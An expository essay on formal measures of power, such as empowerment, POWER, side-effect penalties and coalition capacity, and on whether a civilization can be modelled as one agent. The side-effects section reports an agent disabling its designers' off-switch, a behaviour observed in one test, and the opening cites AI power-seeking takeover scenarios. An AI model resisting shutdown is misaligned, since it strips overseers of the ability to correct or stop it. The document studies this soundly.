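# Measuring the Power and Reachable Futures of a Whole Civilization

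## Three measures of what a single agent can bring about

A civilization's power here means the range of futures it can still bring about. "Civilization" covers all the people, institutions and machines whose actions jointly shape one future. People who argue about humanity's long-term potential, irreversible damage to the environment or handing decisions over to machines often want to know how much of this power there is, and whether some event would increase or reduce it. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, sketches two futures with advanced AI and closes each with "Humanity has effectively lost control of the future." There is no agreed method for measuring how much control humanity had before such a loss, or how much remained after.

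Such methods exist for a single agent, meaning anything that observes and acts, such as an animal, a robot or a program. The simplest is to count the states the agent can still reach. Empowerment, which dates from 2005, measures in bits how much difference an agent's actions can make to what it later observes. POWER, written in capitals to mark the technical sense, averages how well the agent could do across many possible goals. Researchers built these measures for robots in mazes and programs in simple games, so this section gives the formulas first and then the assumptions they rely on.

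### States, actions and a fork in the road

The formulas all start from a Markov decision process, a world model made of states (the situations the world can be in), actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. Time moves in steps, and the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The results describe the real world only so far as the model is accurate.

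A calculation also needs a horizon, which is how far ahead it runs. One can set the horizon as a number of steps, n, and ignore everything later, or use a discount factor γ, a number below 1, and multiply a reward t steps away by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now.

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of k equally likely items takes log₂ k bits, which is 1 for two items, about 1.58 for three and 2 for four.

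One small example illustrates all the measures. A traveller stands at a fork and has the same three moves in every state. At the fork, move 1 leads to the left road, and moves 2 and 3 lead to the right road. From the left road, all three moves lead to the same valley. From the right road, each move leads to a different valley. No valley has a way out, so the left road has one possible permanent outcome and the right road has three. No paper contains this example, so the numbers below are calculated directly from the published formulas.

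An agent's reachable set is the set of states it can get to from its current state within a stated horizon. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines REACH(s, a) as the set of states that the agent reaches with positive probability after taking action a in state s. If we count only the valleys, the left road has 1 and the right road has 3. This count is easy to understand but crude, because a valley that the traveller would reach once in a million attempts adds as much to it as a valley the traveller would reach every time.

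### Empowerment

In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) ask, "Is it better for you to own a corkscrew or not?" Most people would say yes, even with no bottle in sight, which they take as a sign that people value being prepared for whatever they turn out to need. Players of the board game Othello use a rough measure of this, called mobility, which is the number of moves open to a player. Counting moves is not enough in general, though, because an agent with a hundred different actions that all produce the same result has no control over anything.

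In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed to treat the agent as the sender of a message. The action is the signal that goes in, the world is a possibly noisy channel, and what the agent later observes is the signal that comes out. Information theory already had a measure of how much such a channel can carry. Write A for the action and S′ for the later observed state. Their mutual information is

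I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

where H(S′) is the uncertainty about the later state, in bits, before one knows the action, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows it. The difference is what the action tells about the result. It depends on how often the agent uses each action, and an agent that always does the same thing transmits nothing. Empowerment therefore takes the best case:

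Empowerment = max I(A; S′), over all ways of choosing the probabilities of the actions

This maximum is the channel capacity. For a horizon of n steps, A stands for a sequence of n actions and S′ for the observation after the last one. The capacity describes what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does.

In a deterministic world, each action has exactly one result, so knowing the action removes all uncertainty about the result. H(S′ | A) is therefore 0, and only H(S′) remains. Uncertainty over k possible states is greatest when all k are equally likely, and it then equals log₂ k. The agent can choose its actions so that they are equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states that the agent can tell apart and can reach in exactly n steps.

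On the left road the traveller has three moves but only one result, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits. On the right road the three moves have three results, which gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. At the fork, with a horizon of two steps, nine sequences of moves lead to only four valleys, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits, because duplicate routes to the same valley add nothing. The maximisation also affects the result here. A traveller who picked among the nine sequences with equal probability would enter the left valley a third of the time, and this uneven spread would carry only 1.97 bits.

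Empowerment differs from the plain count of reachable valleys when moves are noisy. Suppose that each move on the right road leads to its intended valley with probability 0.8 and to each of the other two with probability 0.1. The traveller can still reach all three valleys but can no longer rely on reaching the chosen one, so the channel capacity falls from 1.58 bits to 0.66.

An agent's empowerment depends on what it can perceive as well as what it can do. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv calculated empowerment for an agent on an infinite square grid that can step in four directions or stand still. It can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, which for five steps is 61 cells, or 5.93 bits. They then added a box that the agent can push. Near the box, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could now bring about different combinations of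 its own position and the box's. When they removed the box's position from the agent's observations, empowerment returned to 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent could still push the box. In *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, Chen and Prokopenko (2024) state that only information that is both actionable and perceivable contributes to empowerment.

Klyubin and colleagues had more than grids in mind when they proposed the measure. To motivate it, they remark that "Humans and even states strive for money, power and control." They were suggesting what the idea might explain, but they did not compute the measure for a political state, and their formula has only one actuator and one sensor.

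### POWER

Empowerment contains no goals. Turner, Smith and their co-authors start from goals, on the view that power is the ability to achieve a wide range of them. They define the POWER of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V∗(s) − R(s)]

R is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state and stands for one possible goal. V∗(s), the attainable utility of that goal, is the total discounted reward the agent would expect from state s onwards if it followed the best policy for R. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent is already there and cannot change it. E is the average over a distribution of reward functions, which the person applying the measure has to supply.

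Subtracting R(s) leaves rewards with weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). The factor in front, (1 − γ)/γ, is the inverse of that total. Multiplying by it turns the weighted sum of rewards into a weighted average, so rewards between 0 and 1 always give a POWER between 0 and 1.

Under the usual distribution, each state's reward is independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A traveller on the left road gets the reward of its single valley, which averages 0.5. A traveller on the right road can pick the best of three. The chance that k independent draws all fall below x is x to the power k, so the largest draw averages k/(k + 1), or 0.75 for three valleys. These averages hold at any discount factor because the valleys are only one step away. With longer roads, the rewards of places along the way would also enter the sum, and POWER would tend to k/(k + 1) as γ approaches 1.

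The traveller in a dead end has no choice but still has a POWER of 0.5, because an arbitrary state half satisfies an arbitrary goal on average. Empowerment is 0 when an agent has no choice, which is more natural.

The fork shows how the discount factor γ affects POWER. When γ is close to 0, only the next step matters, so the traveller is in effect choosing between two roads and POWER is close to 2/3. When γ is close to 1, the final valley is nearly all that matters, so the traveller is in effect choosing among four valleys and POWER is close to 4/5.

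POWER also depends on whether an agent can stay in the state it prefers. Turner and colleagues give the example of a state where the agent can either remain or move to a neighbouring state, from which it must return on the next step. The agent can therefore occupy the neighbouring state only every other step. As γ approaches 1, its POWER tends to 7/12, or about 0.58. If it could stay permanently in either state, the limit would be about 0.67.

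Turner and colleagues argue that POWER handles some situations better than empowerment does. For example, suppose a traveller passes one of two inns and ends in one of two towns. In one country the choice of inn determines the town, while in another the traveller can choose both freely. Empowerment over the final state is 1 bit in both countries, though the second traveller has more control over the journey. POWER is higher for the second traveller because some goals concern the inn as well as the town. This objection is fair to raise against the standard formula, but it is weaker against the general idea of empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had already allowed the measure to use the whole sequence of observations instead of a single reading at the end, and Turner and colleagues accept that a similar adjustment might solve the problem.

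### Same order, different distances

The right road scores higher than the left on every measure so far, with 3 against 1, 1.58 bits against 0, and 0.75 against 0.5. The measures agree because each one increases with the number of outcomes k when outcomes are permanent, certain and distinguishable, and their rewards are independent draws from one distribution. Under these conditions the measures always rank two branches the same way, although they increase at very different rates.

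| Permanent outcomes within reach | Empowerment, bits | POWER, uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 2.58 | 0.857 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 0.9990 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.93 | 0.999999 |

Suppose an event cuts the number of outcomes within reach from a million to a thousand. The count falls by 99.9%, empowerment by half, and POWER by about a thousandth. In this example, the choice of measure alone determines whether the event looks catastrophic or trivial. For anything with as many possible futures as a civilization, this disagreement seems to matter more than the measures' agreement on order.

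The reason for using the logarithm is that it makes independent choices add up. Someone who makes two separate choices among three options has nine combined outcomes and 3.17 bits, twice the 1.58 bits of one choice. POWER flattens for a different reason, which is that rewards are assumed to be uniformly distributed. If every outcome has an even chance of being worth more than 0.5, a thousand outcomes almost surely include an excellent one, and further outcomes hardly help. POWER flattens much later when goals are harder to satisfy. Suppose each outcome is worth 1 with probability one in a thousand and 0 otherwise. Then one outcome gives a POWER of 0.001, three give 0.003, a thousand give 0.63, and a million give practically 1. Over the lower part of this range, POWER is nearly proportional to the number of outcomes. So how far apart POWER places two numbers of outcomes depends largely on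 how hard the goals are assumed to be to satisfy.

The measures agree more often on the order, but they can rank roads differently too. The noisy right road from before, with three valleys and an 80% success rate, beats a road that leads reliably to either of two valleys on the count, 3 to 2, and narrowly on POWER, 0.675 to 0.667. It loses on empowerment, 0.66 bits to 1. Empowerment measures channel capacity, which noise reduces. POWER is less affected because an agent with a goal can tolerate an occasional miss if the valley it aims for is good enough.

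Uneven goals can also upset the order. A distribution that puts all reward on the left valley gives the left road the higher POWER, and Turner and colleagues point out that a suitable distribution can give even a dead end the maximum. They therefore prove a theorem about what holds for most distributions. If the options at one state contain a copy of the options at another, then, among all the ways of shuffling which states get which rewards, at least as many favour the state with more options as favour the other. At the fork, of the four reward functions that give 1 to a single valley and 0 to everything else, three favour the right road and one favours the left. This is enough to rank the right road higher if there is no reason to think one valley is more likely to be wanted than another, but the theorem does not guarantee that ranking when there is such a reason.

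### Scoring what an action closes off

The measures above assign a level of power to a state. A related group of formulas measures the change an action causes. These formulas come from work on side effects, where designers want, for example, a robot to fetch a parcel without breaking a vase on the way, but cannot list in advance everything it should leave intact.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, compares what the agent could still achieve after an action with what it could still achieve after doing nothing. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions. For the i-th of them, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent can expect to collect if it takes action a in state s and then does its best for that reward. With ∅ for the action of doing nothing, the penalty is

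PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The penalty is then divided by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), and the agent maximises its ordinary reward minus λ times the result. A larger λ makes the agent more cautious.

Suppose the traveller can also wait at the fork, but nowhere else, and has four auxiliary goals, one for each valley. Going left makes three of the goals unattainable, and for γ near 1 the scaled penalty is close to 0.75. Going right makes one unattainable, for a penalty of about 0.25. With λ at 0.67, the default in the paper's experiments, the traveller would take the left road only if it offered roughly a third of a unit more reward than the right.

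The auxiliary goals need not resemble the designer's goal. In the experiments, an agent moved about small grids containing crates, vases and people, and its auxiliary reward functions were random numbers. Five such functions were enough, even though it would probably take an enormous number before any came close to "cause no side effects". The authors take this as evidence that the attainable utilities of different goals tend to rise and fall together. If this holds more widely, it would help people measure options without knowing what they are for, but small grids are limited support for so general a claim. Turner's dissertation reports that the same approach works in larger simulated environments, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends it by letting other scoring functions replace the attainable utilities and by adjusting λ while the system runs.

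Relative reachability works on states where attainable utility preservation works on goals. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, first define how reachable a state y is from a state x. Without discounting, Reach(x; y) is the probability of ever arriving at y under the policy that makes arrival most likely. They then compare the current state c with a baseline state b, for example the state that would have resulted from doing nothing:

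d(c; b) = (1/N) · Σ max(Reach(b; y) − Reach(c; y), 0), summed over all N states y

This is the average loss of reachability. The fork example has seven states: the fork itself, two roads and four valleys. Compared with waiting, a traveller who goes left loses access to five of them and one who goes right loses access to three, so the scores are 0.71 and 0.43. The gap is narrower than under attainable utility preservation because both choices also lose the fork and the untaken road. Krakovna and her co-authors suggest giving more weight to states that matter more, and counting only the valleys would bring the scores back to 0.75 and 0.25.

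An older criterion is whether the agent can get back to the baseline. At the fork it gives both roads the worst score, 1, since neither leads back. Krakovna and colleagues tested its effect on behaviour in a grid where the agent must push a box aside, and where the shortest path jams the box in a corner for good. Both pushes are irreversible, so the older criterion penalized them equally, and the agent using it jammed the box. Agents with either of the finer penalties took the longer way and pushed the box to where it could still move.

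Krakovna and her co-authors explain that using the drop in empowerment as the penalty would miss some changes. If an action removes one reachable state and adds another, the number of reachable states stays the same, and empowerment may too. In their example, an agent replaces a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase. Even an exact measure of power doesn't show which futures are reachable, but a state-by-state comparison detects the exchange.

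The choice of baseline can also cause problems. In one test, a dish of sushi travelled along a belt towards a hungry person. When the penalty compared the world with its starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt, because eating is irreversible. When the penalty instead compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from the belt put it back afterwards to cancel its own effect. The version that worked compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. Even this fails where doing nothing has drastic effects. If a driver on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so almost any other action looks harmless by comparison.

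Researchers also disagree about whether to penalise gains. Relative reachability penalises only losses, while attainable utility preservation penalises any change. Turner and colleagues defend the broader penalty by considering an agent whose designers are about to switch it off. Disabling the switch increases what the agent can attain, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues found this behaviour in one of their tests, but they also note that penalising all change gets in the way of improvements. That may be a reasonable trade-off in a safeguard on a machine, but it would be odd for a measure of how a society is doing to count the discovery of a new medicine against it.

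### What the formulas take for granted

Each formula requires a single decision-maker, a fixed set of actions, a description of states and a time horizon. A programmer specifies all four for a robot in a grid, but anyone applying the formulas to a civilization has to define them first.

Channel capacity and POWER are both maxima, so they assume an agent that can choose the best option. Klyubin and colleagues say that channel capacity requires complete control over the input, and they picture an agent with "free will" that can perform any sequence of actions. POWER requires one agent that knows the best policy for every goal and follows it from the first step to the last. This assumption can overstate even an individual's power. As Turner and colleagues observe, there is a policy by which any reader buys the winning lottery ticket, yet nobody would call that the power to win the lottery. They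 therefore define a second version, which replaces the best policy with the best one the agent knows of. Their example has five final states, two of which are each reached by a single action among an astronomical number of useless ones. With uniformly distributed rewards, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 0.5, one that knows how to reach three of the states has 0.75, and one that knows how to reach all five has 0.83. The second version accounts for an agent's ignorance, but it still assumes a single agent, whereas in a civilization billions of people choose separately and nobody picks the policy for all of them.

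*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) bases its restatement of empowerment on an interface, which is a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations that stay the same at every step. Empowerment is then the maximum over a stated class of agents, and a narrower class (less memory, less computing power, a clumsier body) can only lower the result. Societies invent new actions over time, so any list drawn up today would leave out those invented in the next century. The penalties also require an action of doing nothing, and it is hard to say what it would mean for a whole civilization to do nothing for a step.

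States are no easier to define. Klyubin and his co-authors ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right, and answer that it depends on what one looks at. Similarly, the pushable box adds almost 2 bits of empowerment for an agent that perceives it and none for one that does not. Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows about its present position. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) describes an agent that can move in four directions on an open grid. The agent has 2 bits of empowerment if it knows where it is, but none if it has no idea, because it then cannot predict what it will observe after any move. A civilization knows its own position only partly, and no one has an inventory of its possible states.

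The horizon also has to be chosen. In a maze of a hundred cells, Klyubin and colleagues found that empowerment ranged from 1 to 2.32 bits for one step and from 4.50 to 6.41 bits for ten, depending on the cell. One can compute empowerment in a maze for several horizons and compare the results. A civilization has no fixed end, and choosing n or γ for it also means deciding how many generations count.

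## Treating a civilization as one agent with a joint action space

The single-agent formulas would apply unchanged to a civilization if the whole civilization counted as one agent. Its actions would then be joint actions, each combining one action from every member. Two travellers with three actions each have nine joint actions, and eight billion people with two actions each have 2 to the power of eight billion. Philosophers who write about humanity's long-term future often treat humanity roughly as a single agent, though without the formulas.

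### The futures still open to humanity

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) bases his account of the worst possible disasters on humanity's long-term potential. He writes that losing this potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures", through extinction, a collapse with no recovery or a dystopia that never ends. Maheshwari's review of the book, *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, explains the potential as what humanity can achieve through the combined actions of every human. Potential in this sense is close to a reachable set, with humanity as the agent instead of the traveller at the fork.

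Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* notes that Ord deliberately leaves open how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. That set includes futures with centuries of war and mass suffering. Maheshwari points out that ruling those out would also count as a loss unless we restrict the set to good futures, and then someone has to decide which futures are good.

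Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers three possible meanings of "potential". One of her test cases is a world dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, with about a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. To compare the meanings, we can assign illustrative values of 100 to a free future and 0 to the dictatorship.

Potential could be defined as the value of the best future that remains possible. The takeover would then leave potential at 100, because a free future is still possible. Greaves objects that this ignores how unlikely the free future has become. She adds that hardly anything becomes strictly impossible, since a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore whatever humanity had lost. A plain count of reachable states has the same weakness.

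Potential could instead mean expected value, the average value of possible futures weighted by their probabilities. The takeover then leaves an expected value of 1, which matches the intuition that something terrible has happened. Greaves settles on this meaning and accepts that it makes the term "potential" redundant.

Potential could also mean expected value assuming that humanity follows its best course. Under this definition, the figure returns to 100 if a general refusal to obey would end the regime. Greaves rejects the definition because many of the scenarios people fear count as catastrophes due to the expectation that humanity won't follow its best course.

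Expected value is an awkward replacement in a measure of power, though, because it falls whenever people seem likely to choose badly, even if they keep every option they had. Assuming the best course is much closer to the single-agent measures, because it gives the attainable utility of one particular goal with humanity as the agent. But Greaves's objection still applies, because humanity's joint actions include the dictator resigning and the guards going home. Measured over joint actions, humanity has as much power after the takeover as before, even though nearly everyone has lost most of theirs. A definition of "the futures still open to humanity" therefore needs to specify which people they are open to and how well those people can coordinate.

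### Two agents and one outcome

Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, quantify the coordination part of that question for the smallest possible group. Agents A and B act at the same moment, and their actions together determine one result, R. Both see the whole result, the starting state is fixed, and the model covers a single step. Engineers call this a multiple-access channel, where several senders share one receiver, like phones using the same mast.

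The paper compares two capacities:

Total capacity = max I(A, B; R), over independent choices, where p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b)

Joint capacity = max I(A, B; R), over all joint distributions p(a, b)

Joint capacity is ordinary empowerment with the pair treated as a single agent. Total capacity is the same measure when each agent has to randomise separately. Total capacity can never exceed joint capacity, because independent choices are a special case of joint ones and allowing more candidates cannot lower a maximum.

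For example, suppose two people each choose 0 or 1. If they agree, their choice is the outcome, and if they disagree, a fair coin decides. Capdepuy and colleagues include this channel among their examples, but the bit values below and the extension to larger groups are new calculations from the formulas. If the two coordinate, they always choose alike, picking 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The outcome then always matches their choice, so their joint capacity is 1 bit. If they choose independently, they do best by each picking 0 and 1 equally often. They then disagree half the time, and each disagreement adds one bit of coin-flip noise, so their total capacity is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits.

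The model represents the source of coordination as a signal C that both agents receive, such as a radio announcement. Capdepuy and colleagues prove that the signal adds nothing once the information it already contained is discounted. The relevant quantity is I(A, B; R | C), the information that the actions send to the outcome beyond what C reveals. Given any particular announcement, the two agents choose independently, so this information is at most the total capacity, and so is its average over announcements. In the example, a pair that obeys the announcement controls the outcome perfectly, but someone who heard the announcement learns nothing new from the outcome.

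Whether to discount the signal seems to depend on who produced it. The discount is right if the pair merely react to the weather, since they did not make that choice, but if the signal is the result of their own vote or negotiation, discounting it removes the decision we want to measure. However, a one-step model leaves out the vote, which is an earlier step with its own channel. Capdepuy and colleagues note that over several steps, a coordination signal would have to travel through the shared environment and compete for capacity with everything else the agents want to do.

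A single capacity also hides how influence divides between the two. The capacity region lists the possible pairs of individual rates, r_A and r_B:

r_A ≤ I(A; R | B), r_B ≤ I(B; R | A), r_A + r_B ≤ I(A, B; R)

When both people in the example choose evenly, each rate can reach 0.31 bits but the sum cannot exceed 0.5, so if one person has 0.31, the other has at most 0.19. In practice, neither knows what the other is about to do, so the paper also defines a region in which each knows only the shared signal. That signal lets them take turns, and while one person holds still, the other's choice can carry up to 0.32 bits. Taking turns allows new ways to divide the combined rate but does not raise it.

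### How much coordination adds

Capdepuy and colleagues searched small channels by computer to see how far joint capacity can exceed total capacity. Each agent had two actions, there were four possible results, and all probabilities were multiples of a quarter. That allows 35 probability distributions for each of the four joint actions, and so 35⁴ = 1,500,625 channels. Joint capacity was never more than twice total capacity in any of them. They found no exceptions when they searched with other numbers of actions and results, but they offer no proof that the limit always holds. In the agreement example, joint capacity is exactly twice total capacity.

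The paper also finds that a pair can gain more capacity than the amount of coordination it uses, measured as the mutual information between the two actions, though this did not happen in most of the channels checked. In one channel where it did, the output is the number of agents that chose 1. Independent agents get 1.5 bits out of this channel. If they agree two-thirds of the time instead of half, they get log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. They gain 0.085 bits using only 0.082 bits of coordination. The paper has no explanation for this, but suggests that the channel may use the shared information twice.

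Capdepuy and colleagues sort channels into three classes. In a non-interfering channel, each agent affects a separate part of the result, and coordination can only reduce the information sent. In a weakly interfering channel, such as one whose result shows only whether the two choices differ, joint capacity equals total capacity, but shared information allows new ways to divide the capacity. In a strongly interfering channel, such as the agreement example, joint capacity is higher than total capacity.

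Small changes in what agents can do may move a situation from one class to another. In one experiment, two agents stood on a line of tiles. Each could step left or right, but they could not share a tile. If both headed for the same empty tile, chance decided who got it. With only these two moves, the pair had 2 bits with or without coordination, even when the agents stood side by side. A second version of the experiment also allowed the agents to stay put.

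| Starting position, with staying put allowed | Total capacity, bits | Joint capacity, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 2.5 | 2.58 |
| One tile between them | 2.92 | 3 |
| Two tiles between them | 3.17 | 3.17 |

Here coordination adds about 3% at close range and nothing at longer range, but it doubles capacity in the agreement example. The size of the effect depends almost entirely on the rule that turns separate choices into a result, so there is no general correction factor for a civilization.

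### From two people to many

The doubling limit also fails with three or more people. Suppose n people each choose 0 or 1 under a unanimity rule. If they all agree, the outcome matches their choice, and otherwise a coin flip determines it. Joint capacity is 1 bit for any group size. If everyone chooses evenly and independently, the information sent is 2^(1 − n) bits, or about 0.002 bits for ten people.

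A large group does better if all but one person always make the same choice. Suppose everyone else always chooses 1 and the last person chooses 1 three-fifths of the time. The outcome is then 1 with probability 0.8, which amounts to 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The coin accounts for 0.4 bits of that, leaving log₂(5/4), or 0.32 bits. Total capacity is 0.5 bits for two people and 0.33 for three, and it approaches 0.32 from above as the group grows. Coordination therefore multiplies the capacity of a large group by slightly more than three.

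The factor has no upper limit as the number of options grows. If a very large group chooses among 1,024 options, and the outcome is again random unless everyone agrees, joint capacity is 10 bits. Without correlated choices, at most one option can have a real chance of unanimous support, so the outcome can show only whether everyone chose the option fixed in advance. Total capacity is then just under 1 bit.

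Total capacity is a generous measure of what a group can do without coordination, because the formula assumes the best set of independent habits. When that set requires all but one member to hold still, somebody has to arrange it, because a crowd of strangers would not find it by luck.

Another problem is that joint capacity can be at its maximum even when nobody chooses the outcome. In a majority vote between two options with an odd number of voters, the votes completely determine the result. Joint capacity is therefore 1 bit, and even people who vote by tossing coins transmit that full bit. Capacity measures how much the outcome depends on everyone's actions taken together, and a market price or a traffic jam can depend completely on those actions without anyone having decided on it.

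Missing communication has less effect on POWER. If the members share a goal and know which outcome it favours, they all pick that outcome without needing to communicate. With uniform rewards, the group's POWER is 2/3 whether or not its members can communicate. Communication matters only if the members' goals differ or if two joint actions are equally good, as with driving on the left or on the right.

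*Two Agents Acting as One* (Harder, Polani and Nehaniv, 2010) compared a single controller that chose both agents' moves with a separate controller for each agent. The agents, on grids of up to 42 cells, had to occupy two adjacent goal cells in as few steps as possible. When the researchers limited how much information about the grid could influence the moves, the shared controller did better, but its advantage disappeared as the policies approached the optimum. This makes sense because a plan that gives one definite joint action for every situation can always be split into separate instructions for each agent. However, the separate controllers had a full view of the grid, a common goal and an accurate prediction of each other's behaviour, all to a far greater degree than people in a civilization do.

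### What a coalition can guarantee

Most real power belongs to groups larger than one person and smaller than humanity. Game theorists describe this power with effectivity functions, which Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg developed in the early 1980s. An effectivity function lists the sets of outcomes that each coalition can guarantee. A coalition can guarantee a set if it has a joint action that keeps the outcome inside that set whatever everyone else does, and a smaller set is a stronger guarantee.

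When five people choose between 0 and 1 by majority rule, any three of them can guarantee either outcome, but two cannot guarantee either one. Under unanimity, only all five together can guarantee an outcome. Joint capacity is 1 bit under both rules, so it doesn't show how many people are needed to control the outcome, which most people would regard as the main difference between the two constitutions. A weaker definition of a guarantee lets the coalition see what the others do before it acts. In a game where one player wins by matching the other's coin, that player can guarantee a win only in this weaker sense.

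Alternating-time temporal logic extends such statements over many steps. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman designed it in the late 1990s to check computer systems with several interacting parts. Its basic formula, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ φ, means that coalition C has a strategy that makes φ true whatever the others do. The statement φ can concern the next step, some later step or every later step. For example, the formula can express that a group of countries has a strategy to keep the planet habitable at every future step, even if all other countries refuse to help.

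In their basic form, both tools record only whether a coalition can guarantee an outcome. A coalition that would succeed 999 times in 1,000 therefore ranks no higher than one with no influence. Later versions of the logic add probabilities. The number of coalitions is a bigger obstacle, since n people form 2ⁿ of them, counting the empty one. Heitzig and Potham measure the power of individuals, but remark that one could also define power for every subgroup.

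A group may be able to do less than its members' separate options suggest. In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), the philosopher G. A. Cohen imagines ten people in a locked room with one key. Any of them could use the key to leave, but the door lets only one person out and then closes for good. Each is free to leave as long as nobody else tries, but they are not free to leave together. Cohen argued that workers may be in this position. Any one of them might escape by starting a small business, but there are too few such openings for most workers to do so.

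Treating the ten people's choices as independent greatly overstates what the group can do. Ten independent choices between staying and leaving would have 1,024 combined results, or 10 bits. The room allows only 11, since either nobody leaves or one of the ten does, which gives 3.46 bits. Effectivity functions are also stricter than Cohen about individuals. No single person can guarantee leaving, because someone else may reach the key first, so Cohen's kind of freedom depends on what the others happen to do.

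A group can also do things that none of its members could do alone, such as eradicate smallpox. In the unanimity example, no single person can guarantee either outcome, but all of them together can guarantee whichever one they choose. Knowing what each member can do alone is therefore not enough to work out what the group can do. The world model must also include the rules by which their actions combine.

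### Is humanity an agent at all?

All the joint measures describe what a civilization's members could do if something selected their joint action. In *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, Sandberg (2025) quotes Ord's suggestion of viewing humanity "as a group agent, comprising all of us over all time". Viewing humanity this way raises the question of what would select its joint action.

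Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group is an agent if it forms something like beliefs and aims and acts on them with reasonable consistency. This requires organisation, but not a group mind over and above the members. Suppose a committee of three agrees to build a dam if and only if it is both safe and affordable. One member thinks it is both, another thinks it is safe but too expensive, and the third thinks it is affordable but unsafe. A majority then judges the dam safe and a majority judges it affordable, yet a majority votes against building it. The committee's judgments are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. To avoid this, the committee has to adopt a suitable procedure, such as voting only on safety and cost and letting those results determine the decision.

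Maheshwari describes humanity as fragmented and disorganised across distance and time, and doubts that it has any procedure of this kind. Sandberg agrees about the present but is more hopeful. He thinks institutions let humanity reflect on what it is doing but lack sufficient control over its actions, because no authority stands above states. He expects this capacity to grow with global coordination, possibly with help from AI, and does not think it requires a single world government.

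Sandberg also answers a more radical objection, that general laws of economics and sociology fix the course of history whatever individuals decide, much as the pressure of a gas does not depend on the path of any one molecule. If this were true, most of the joint action space would be unreachable in practice. He replies that small events sometimes have large effects. The Bretton Woods conference of 1944 set up the postwar monetary system, and its result depended on who attended and a fair amount of chance. This is good evidence that history could have gone differently, but weaker evidence that humanity chose its course. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, another of his examples, is better evidence of collective choice, because governments recognised that damage to the ozone layer was a common danger, agreed on a response and largely carried it out. Agency is therefore a matter of degree and varies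 by subject, since a group may meet List and Pettit's conditions on one question and fail them on most others.

Treating a civilization as one agent "over all time" is harder still. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) counts as human any civilization that traces to the current human population, including one led by engineered beings, so the group's membership changes as it acts. People alive today can advise or constrain their successors but cannot negotiate with them or make them keep to a plan. They therefore cannot supply the single lasting policy that POWER requires.

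### Three candidate action spaces

Anyone measuring a civilization's power or reachable futures has to decide which joint actions to allow. At least three choices are defensible: every combination of members' actions, the decisions that existing institutions can carry out, and whatever people do with no coordination.

This modeling choice can matter a lot, even in a simple example. Suppose 1,001 people each choose 0 or 1, and a council stands in for existing institutions. The council announces a choice, and each person independently follows it with probability 99.9% and otherwise does the opposite. The chance that everyone follows it is only 37%. The 37% figure is again a new calculation.

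| Who selects the joint action | Unanimity rule, bits | Majority rule, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Full coordination | 1 | 1 |
| A council with 99.9% compliance | 0.10 | almost exactly 1 |
| Independent choices with the best prearranged habits | 0.32 | 1 |
| Independent coin tosses | practically 0 | 1 |

Assuming full coordination gives an upper bound on a civilization's power for a given list of actions, so it understates power only if the list is incomplete. It overstates what people can do when the difficulty is getting them to cooperate. For example, two armies at war count as able to go home, and a dictatorship does not reduce measured power. The bound is still useful for losses that cooperation could not undo, such as extinction or the exhaustion of a resource that has no substitute. If power falls even under full coordination, better politics will not restore it.

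An action space built from existing institutions contains the laws, treaties, budgets and orders they can issue, together with the probability that people comply. This seems closest to what most people mean by humanity's control over its future, and it counts a dictatorship as a loss for everyone outside the regime. The results are sensitive to detail. In the council example, almost perfect obedience yields a tenth of a bit under one rule and nearly a full bit under another. A modeller who takes the formal powers of institutions at face value will overstate what they can do. Treating today's institutions as permanent understates what people can do, because people also found new institutions and overthrow old ones. That error may be small over a few years, but probably not over a century. Modellers can correct it by making institutions part of the state of the world, so that reforming them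 becomes an available action, but this requires a working theory of how institutions arise and fail.

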